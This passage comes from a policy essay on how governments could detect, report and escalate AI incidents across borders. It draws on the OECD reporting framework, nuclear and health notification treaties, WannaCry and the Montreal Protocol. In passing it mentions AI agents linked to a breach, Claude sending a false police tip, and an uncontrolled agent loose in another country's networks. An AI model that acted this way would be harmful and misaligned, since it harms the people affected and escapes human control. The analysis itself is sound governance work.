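The pattern criterion is meant for incidents that look minor individually. Gomez and colleagues count incidents as related if they occur within a set period, which is longer for causes that take longer to become visible. The period is about 30 days for incidents that share a technical component, 60 days for those that share a setting, such as companion chatbots, and 90 days for similar behaviour in different models.

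Suppose a country treats serious psychological harm to 15 people as severe enough to escalate. Five developers each learn of four cases in two months. None of them reaches 15, but together they have 20, so only an office that receives reports from all five can see that the threshold has been passed.

The summer of 2026 shows how late such an office might be in connecting incidents. The Medicare breach, the Hugging Face attack and the false police tip from Anthropic's Claude all happened within 29 days, between 19 June and 18 July. OpenAI had recorded its two incidents by mid-August, but Anthropic did not find the tip until late September, so no office could have assembled all three before then. The periods therefore have to be measured between the dates the incidents happened, regardless of when people discover them, and officials have to recheck old cases as new reports arrive.

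Adding up harm also gives a total of zero for three escapes that hurt nobody, even if they reveal the same dangerous fault, so an office could count events as well. If escapes occur independently and one a month is normal, three or more would occur by chance in about 8 per cent of months. An alert set at three would therefore produce roughly one false alarm a year. Raising it to four would cut that to about one every four years, but the office would react later to a real increase.

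In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, a shorter account of the framework, Gomez and Machado recommend mapping who can observe each stage of an incident before choosing the escalation points. They suggest that companies could start by sharing combined figures, which would reveal some patterns without a full exchange of data.

### The OECD's common reporting form

Reports are hard to combine if each country describes incidents differently. In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria. These include the date and description of the event, the type and severity of harm, the people affected, the economic sector, and the AI system's data, model and task. The framework is voluntary, and countries can adapt it to their own laws.

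The OECD also separates an AI incident, in which harm has occurred, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to one. That distinction would have helped in September. If OpenAI's email to Services Australia had been a standard form with fields for the AI system's role and autonomy, staff might have seen at once that the problem was more than a faulty website. Common fields also make it easier to find related cases and avoid counting an event twice when two countries report it.

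But the OECD framework sets no deadline, names no emergency contact and doesn't authorize anyone to share confidential information. Even if OpenAI had filled in all 29 criteria correctly, it could still have sent the form to the same public inbox 83 days after the breach.

Existing vocabularies also classify the same events in ways that are hard to match. Gomez and colleagues use a severity scale with five levels, but describe an OECD scheme with three, ranging from incident to disaster. The EU and California also define a reportable incident differently. A table can translate some of these terms, but an event that must be reported in the EU still might not have to be reported in California.

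### Warnings about what a model can do

The escalation framework starts when somebody detects an incident. Suppose a developer finds in testing that a new model can attack power grids, but the model is secure and has not misbehaved. None of the three immediate triggers applies, and there is no near miss to share. Other countries would get no warning, even though this is when they would have the most time to prepare.

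Existing arrangements do not fill this gap, because none is at once compulsory, international and specific to AI. Gomez and colleagues found that the EU's systems for financial firms and cybersecurity work well, but that they catch AI incidents only as a by-product and do not coordinate with countries outside the EU. The commitments from the AI summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris cover AI but are voluntary and set no thresholds for triggering action.

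Governments can still warn each other informally. In June 2026 Australia's spy agency co-signed an urgent joint warning about AI-powered cyberattacks, according to Insurance Business' *Australia's spy agency co-signs an urgent AI cyber warning* (2026). The article appeared within a week of the Medicare breach, which the Australian government did not learn about for more than two months. A general warning can lead organizations to improve their security, but a particular agency can't learn from it that it has already been breached.

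More specific warnings are harder to share. The US government classifies the benchmark it uses to identify covered frontier models, so it may be unable to share the result with an ally without revealing something about the test. Developers also want to protect commercial secrets, and may fear that a foreign regulator will use a candid warning against them. Some secrecy protects the public, because a full description of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers as well as defenders. An intelligence agency may instead stay silent because it wants to exploit the flaw itself.

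Defenders rarely need all the secret details behind a warning. A hospital has to know which software to repair and how urgently, but it doesn't need the model's test score or the method of attack. A government could therefore send allies a short warning that names the type of capability, the systems at risk, the recommended protection and the date by which attackers might have a similar model. Without the evidence, recipients have to trust the sender, and a country asked to shut down an important system may reasonably want proof.

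Secrets are also hard to remove from a warning when the capability itself reveals where to look. OpenAI and Anthropic faced this problem in December, when they restricted access to their models' findings about weaknesses in cryptography. Naming the affected method would help defenders replace it but also show attackers what to study. In such a case, a government might have to warn a few trusted technical bodies abroad and wait for a repair before telling anyone else.

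## Why cross-border policy is slow, and what can be agreed in advance

A government can share a warning with trusted bodies abroad only if it already knows which bodies those are and what they will do with the information. Settling that usually takes an international agreement. The main agreements on AI have taken years, and none sets a deadline for warning another country about a dangerous model.

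### How long the main AI agreements have taken

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 with no specific rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers were still debating the proposal when OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, so they had to add rules for these models. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) dates the start of enforcement for general-purpose models to 2 August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

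The last year of that wait was deliberate. Developers had to comply from August 2025, and the European Commission says its AI Office spent the year collecting information from them and discussing how to reduce risks. The office therefore had some experience when it gained the power to impose fines, but the panel of 60 independent scientists that can send it alerts had only recently first met.

Other parts of the Act are late. Most rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because the technical standards and national authorities that companies needed were not ready. The postponement itself took more than eight months. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and the European Parliament did not vote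 on it until 16 June 2026, according to a note from the Council of the EU (2026). It took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only one ratification, which the European Union made on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Eunews reported when the treaty opened for signature that it would take effect three months after five ratifications, at least three of them from member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member states.

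Governments have moved faster at summits but agreed on less. They first met to discuss frontier AI at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In Seoul the following May, 27 countries and the EU said they would develop proposals on thresholds for severe risks in time for the next summit, in Paris. That summit, in February 2025, produced no such thresholds, and the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign its declaration.

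New models appeared much more often. In 2026 Anthropic released a successor to Mythos Preview about two months after announcing the earlier model, and OpenAI was testing Astra within a month of GPT-5.6 Sol's public release. The table assumes one major release every two months, which is slower than the two companies' combined pace.

| Process | Period | Months | Release intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
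| AI Act, from proposal to enforcement for general-purpose models | April 2021 to August 2026 | 63 | About 32 |
| AI Act, from proposal to the last high-risk rules | April 2021 to August 2028 | 87 | About 44 |
| Postponement of the high-risk rules | November 2025 to July 2026 | 8 | 4 |
| Council of Europe convention, from signature to now | September 2024 to December 2026, not yet in force | 27 | About 13 |
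| Summits, from Bletchley to Paris | November 2023 to February 2025, no thresholds agreed | 15 | About 8 |

A law that is slow to pass can still be useful if it doesn't depend on details that change. For example, the AI Act's power to demand documents works as well on a 2026 model as on one from 2023. Delay matters most for rules that specify a capability, a test or an amount of computing power, and for warnings, which are useless once there is no time left to act on them.

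### What causes the delay

Ebner, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, attribute slow and fragmented diplomacy to geopolitical competition, private interests, uncertainty and low trust. Procedure also causes delay, which a good treaty lawyer can reduce, though legal skill can do little about distrust.

Consensus rules give every participant a veto. If each country independently has a 95 per cent chance of accepting a text by a certain date, the chance that all of them accept it is 77 per cent for five countries, 24 per cent for 28, and about one in 20,000 for the 193 members of the United Nations. Governments influence each other, so agreement is more likely than this once the large powers have joined, and less likely if one of them refuses. UN talks on autonomous weapons, which work by consensus, began in 2014 and have not produced a treaty.

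Ministers can sign a convention quickly, but many countries then need a vote in parliament and changes to domestic law before they can ratify it. In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. Governments also have little reason to hurry when a treaty is not yet in force and their neighbours haven't ratified it.

Officials also disagree about what they are regulating. In December 2025 the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and law, brought together 36 experts from 12 countries to discuss AI incidents. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* reports three disputes over the word "incident": whether it requires proven harm, whether it covers deliberate misuse of a system that worked as designed, and whether it includes gradual effects such as job losses. Two countries could sign an agreement to share information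 about "serious incidents" and still disagree about whether a deepfake fraud was one.

The secrecy that holds back individual warnings also hides the facts an agreement would depend on. Government AI safety institutes see more than most outsiders, but many rely on developers to give them access voluntarily, and they usually have no enforcement power. Regulators with that power often lack the expertise to use it.

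Rivalry between the United States and China affects almost every proposal to limit what developers may build. A separate Athens session, with 76 experts from 16 countries, discussed "red lines", meaning uses or behaviours of AI that nobody should permit. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), participants thought any universal limit on self-improving AI would first require the two countries to coordinate, and expected governments and companies to claim exemptions in the name of winning the race. The rivalry doesn't rule out narrow agreements. In November 2024, presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which was probably easier because neither side had to give up anything it wanted.

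Fear of losing ground is a separate problem, because it also affects allies and countries with no large AI industry. A small country may worry that a developer will withdraw its products rather than follow a strict rule. Some participants at the Athens session expected this to cause a regulatory race to the bottom. Joining a large group is safer for such a country than acting alone, because a developer cannot easily abandon all of the group's customers.

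Competition law deters companies from cooperating on safety. In the United States and the EU, rival firms may not agree to restrict trade, for example by fixing prices or jointly holding back products. Sharing technical details about a security flaw carries fairly little legal risk, but jointly deciding to delay new models is much closer to what the law forbids, even if the motive is safety. Participants at Athens said this concern discourages firms from sharing safety information, and the resulting report recommends safe harbours for such sharing, possibly through the Frontier Model Forum.

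Regulators could do a lot without a new law. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns. Similar guidance for AI could list what firms may share, such as near misses, attack methods and repairs, and exclude prices and launch dates. Such guidance would help less with coordinated shutdowns. Chatham House, a London research institute, recommends that companies prepare synchronised responses, including switching off models when one crosses an agreed red line. Companies would face less risk under competition law if a public authority ordered the shutdown, because they would not be deciding together to withdraw their products.

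### Chernobyl and the duty to give notice

Governments have moved much faster than this after a disaster. The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986. On the morning of 28 April, workers at Sweden's Forsmark power station detected radiation that had not come from their own plant. The Soviet Union first announced the accident that evening, more than two days after the explosion.

On 26 September 1986, 153 days after the Chernobyl explosion, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It took effect on 27 October. If an accident on a country's territory may affect other states, the country must notify them "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and tell them the time, location and nature of the accident. It must do so even if nobody abroad has been hurt, as long as radioactive material may cross a border in amounts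 that matter for safety.

Shock only partly explains the speed. Chatham House credits the disaster with overcoming Cold War obstacles, but also points out that the IAEA gave governments somewhere to negotiate. The agency had published voluntary guidelines on reporting such accidents in January 1985, so diplomats had a text to work from. They also kept the subject narrow by putting mutual assistance in a separate convention. The notification treaty could take effect 30 days after just three states accepted it, whereas the Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications and three months.

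The duty to report a nuclear accident "forthwith" under the Early Notification Convention is weaker than it sounds, because the convention sets no deadline in hours and the country where the accident happened judges first whether it matters to others. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied being the source and no country ever reported a release. The convention may not have required a report, since the amounts were too small to endanger people elsewhere in Europe, but it gave the IAEA no way to find out whether one was required.

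### The 24-hour rule in 2020

The International Health Regulations of 2005 give a country 48 hours to assess an urgent health event and require it to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of concluding that the event may be an international emergency. A few diseases are always notifiable. Any other event must be reported if it meets at least two of four criteria: its effect on public health is serious, it is unusual, it might spread abroad, and other countries might restrict travel or trade.

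The regulations also avoid the ratification problem, because they bind every WHO member that does not reject them within a fixed period (18 months for the 2005 text). Even so, they took effect only in June 2007, more than four years after the WHO's global alert about SARS, the disease that made the negotiations urgent.

The rule's hardest test came with COVID-19:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | WHO staff find a public notice from Wuhan's health commission about cases of pneumonia |
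| 1 January 2020 | The WHO asks China for information |
| 3 January | Chinese officials reply |
| 11–12 January | The genetic sequence of the virus becomes public |
| 20 January | China confirms that the virus spreads between people |
| 22–23 January | The WHO's emergency committee meets and cannot agree |
| 30 January | The WHO declares an international emergency, with cases in 18 other countries |

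The WHO found the first warning on a website, rather than receiving it from a government under the duty to notify. It could follow up because the regulations allow it to use unofficial sources and ask a government to verify them. The government then has 24 hours to give an initial reply, but China took about two days.

The late reply accounts for only a small part of the month between the first notice and the declaration. Incomplete information and the committee's indecision account for more of it. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus about a week before the sequence became public. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed these events for the WHO, concluded in 2021 that the committee could have recommended a declaration on 22 January. It called February 2020 a lost month because many governments waited even after the declaration. In terms of the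 lead-time condition, the decision and the countermeasures each took longer than the report, and a 24-hour deadline cannot shorten either.

Countries may also have good reason to keep quiet. South Africa reported the Omicron variant promptly in November 2021, and within days other governments had banned travellers from southern Africa.

### What carries over to AI

The 1986 convention's low threshold for entry into force and its narrow subject would transfer easily to AI, as would the WHO's right to act on unofficial reports. An AI body with that right could have asked OpenAI and every other large developer about the Hugging Face breach on 16 July 2026, four days before OpenAI linked its agents to the breach, and given them a day to reply.

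Dangerous AI capabilities are harder for other countries to detect than nuclear accidents or disease outbreaks. Radiation from Chernobyl reached Sweden whether or not Moscow admitted to the accident, and a new disease eventually fills hospitals in other countries. A dangerous capability inside a company's servers produces no such sign, so other countries depend on the developer, an insider or a government tester to disclose it. A duty on states to notify each other is also of limited use if the state itself doesn't know. Governments can learn about nuclear accidents and outbreaks through licensing nuclear plants and running health services, but in 2026 officials in Washington learned about unreleased models largely when companies chose to tell them.

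Mengesha adds two difficulties. An AI incident lacks the clear boundary of a reactor accident, because one failure can spread from computer security to laboratory safety. The nuclear and health systems also improved through decades of practice, and there may not be that much time to learn from mistakes with AI. Mengesha therefore wants governments to build the arrangements before the kind of disaster that usually prompts them.

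Chatham House, more resigned to waiting, thinks a significant disruption will probably be needed to end the deadlock on global AI governance. Drawing on the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and COVID-19, it argues that the crises most likely to lead to lasting rules have four features: an undeniable problem, harm that falls equally on all the major powers, a field with trusted experts, and existing institutions. Three cases cannot show that all four are necessary, and the harm from Chernobyl fell far more heavily on the Soviet Union than on the United States. Still, the list fits the AI incidents of 2026, which did little visible harm and were met with responses from national or state governments.

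### Texts and procedures prepared in advance

Chatham House's main recommendation is to draft agreements before they are needed. Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, in which countries agreed to phase down a group of powerful greenhouse gases. American negotiators had a full draft ready years before enough governments supported it, so the final agreement came together quickly. A ready text saves drafting time but doesn't make governments willing to sign it, and even after countries agreed, the amendment did not take effect until January 2019.

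A prepared text needs a fixed core, optional parts that governments can choose to suit the crisis, and enforcement through existing bodies. For AI, the core could be as short as the 1986 convention and set out who must notify whom, what the first notice contains and how many hours a developer's home government has to pass it on. Criteria for escalating an incident could go in an annex.

Standing protocols don't need a new treaty, because an institution can use them whenever a crisis falls within its existing mandate. Chatham House suggests that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI, and that the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies could write procedures for cross-border incidents. Both could convene the right people within hours, but they couldn't order a developer to stop a model, so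 the protocols would have to connect to national powers. Chatham House proposes national emergency rules that take effect automatically under defined conditions and let officials demand data, restrict a system temporarily and open international channels.

Rival governments can also agree in advance on how to communicate in a crisis. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, without settling their larger disputes. A similar line for AI would be most useful when an agent from one country is running uncontrolled in the other's networks and officials there have to decide whether it is an attack.

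### Small groups and shared tests

A few willing governments can start without waiting for the rest. Chatham House favours rapid-response teams drawn from allied countries' AI safety institutes, which already run joint tests and have agreements with developers. Groups such as the G7 or the Five Eyes intelligence alliance already have secure ways to share secrets, while a global body would have to build them.

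The WannaCry malware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. The response showed that an informal network of experts can work well but can also depend heavily on luck. In Britain, security companies and the new National Cyber Security Centre exchanged information quickly, but some hospital trusts shut down their own systems because central advice had not reached them in time. An independent researcher then stopped the spread by registering a web address. The attack led to reforms in Britain but little international governance, because no institution had jurisdiction or a procedure ready.

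Mutual recognition of test results would save countries time. Under an OECD system dating from 1981, participating countries accept each other's chemical safety data if the laboratory followed agreed methods, so manufacturers don't have to repeat the tests in each country. The Athens participants wanted common international standards for testing AI models, which would make similar recognition possible. If five countries each tested a model for 30 days, one after another, the last would finish after 150 days, whereas with mutual recognition all five could use the first country's result after 30 days.

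The disadvantage of accepting a partner's test results is that every government relies on the same test. If each test misses a dangerous capability 20 per cent of the time, three countries testing independently would all miss it in only 0.8 per cent of cases (0.2³), though the real figure would be higher because their mistakes would overlap. Governments could keep most of the benefit of sharing results by acting at once on a partner's finding that a model is dangerous, but accepting a finding of safety only provisionally, until their own testers had checked it.

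### Thresholds that can change without a new treaty

A threshold written into the main text of a treaty is hard to correct. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer avoids this by letting countries tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers without further ratification. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, and the change binds every party, usually after six months. Adding a new group of chemicals still requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

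After the financial crisis, banking regulators began scoring large banks by their importance to the world economy. A bank that scores above a set threshold automatically faces closer supervision and has to hold more capital. Governments agreed on the method once, and the list of banks changes with the scores. An AI agreement could similarly set a procedure for testing models and let a technical committee replace tests once models score near the maximum. The committee would need limits on its discretion, because it could otherwise quietly loosen thresholds as well as tighten them.

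The Athens participants also discussed cryptographic commitments, which could help where thresholds are secret. A developer or government publishes a digital fingerprint of a document without revealing its text. Anyone who later sees the text can check that nobody has altered it. The NSA could do this with its classified threshold, so that cleared reviewers could detect a change made to suit one company. The fingerprint would not show whether the threshold was sensible.

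### Red lines as shared triggers

The most ambitious proposal is for governments to agree on what no AI system may do. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked for an international agreement by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, governments have not reached one. The Athens session that December favoured smaller steps through existing coalitions and laws, and many participants warned that red lines would remain symbolic without a way to check compliance. Some of the lines they discussed would be much easier to check than others:

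| Red line discussed at Athens | Possible evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A public model must not generate child sexual abuse material | Tests of the model and its filters | Testers need legal permission to handle the material |
| A model must not update its own weights in real time | Training records and access logs | Inspectors would need access to a company's systems |
| Nobody may release a model with "superhuman persuasion" | Studies comparing people's influence with and without AI | No agreed level at which influence becomes unacceptable |
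| An AI system must not decide criminal sentences | Court records | A judge may approve the system's advice without really reviewing it |

The first of these is already law in Europe. The same regulation that postponed the high-risk rules bans companies from selling AI systems intended to create such material, or systems that foreseeably produce it and lack adequate safeguards. The EU adopted the regulation seven months after the Athens meeting. Lawmakers could amend an existing Act, the victims were identifiable, and public support was broad. None of this is true of a limit on self-improvement. Participants pointed out that companies already use AI to help build AI, and that any line drawn along that continuum will look arbitrary.

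### When fast action misfires

An automatic, pre-authorised response is fast, but it depends on whoever wrote the trigger having foreseen the situation, and it may target the wrong party. After the Hugging Face breach, a rule that immediately suspended the suspected developer could have punished an innocent one. Attribution can also become a political dispute, as it did over the origin of COVID-19.

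The case for automatic action depends on its cost. It is worthwhile if

*p* × *B* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the alarm is real, *B* is the loss that acting would prevent and *C* is the cost of acting. Suppose that a notice costs $100,000 to handle and could prevent $50 million of damage. It is worth sending if the chance of a real danger exceeds 0.2 per cent. A shutdown that costs $300 million and could prevent $1 billion of damage needs a chance above 30 per cent. The same weak signal can therefore justify an automatic notice and a phone call but not an automatic shutdown. Governments could agree in advance that notices and calls go out automatically, and name the people who decide on anything more expensive.

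Some participants at Athens objected that precautionary rules are speculative, burdensome and easy to attack as "overreach". The criticism is fair when the rules impose detailed duties for dangers nobody has seen, but it applies less to a list of emergency contacts.

Legitimacy is harder to arrange in advance. During the 2008 financial crisis, central banks and finance ministries acted quickly because they could bypass the usual vetoes, and then wrote much of the new system in institutions that rich countries dominated. Poorer countries also suffered from the crisis but had little say in the remedy. A small group of allied AI institutes could likewise leave affected countries with little say, especially if the leading developers are based in its members' countries. Chatham House wants courts and public scrutiny to limit emergency powers, but a court in a member country can do little for people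 outside the group's countries. The group could at least promise to notify every country that an incident affects, including non-members, and to publish its reasons whenever it restricts a model.
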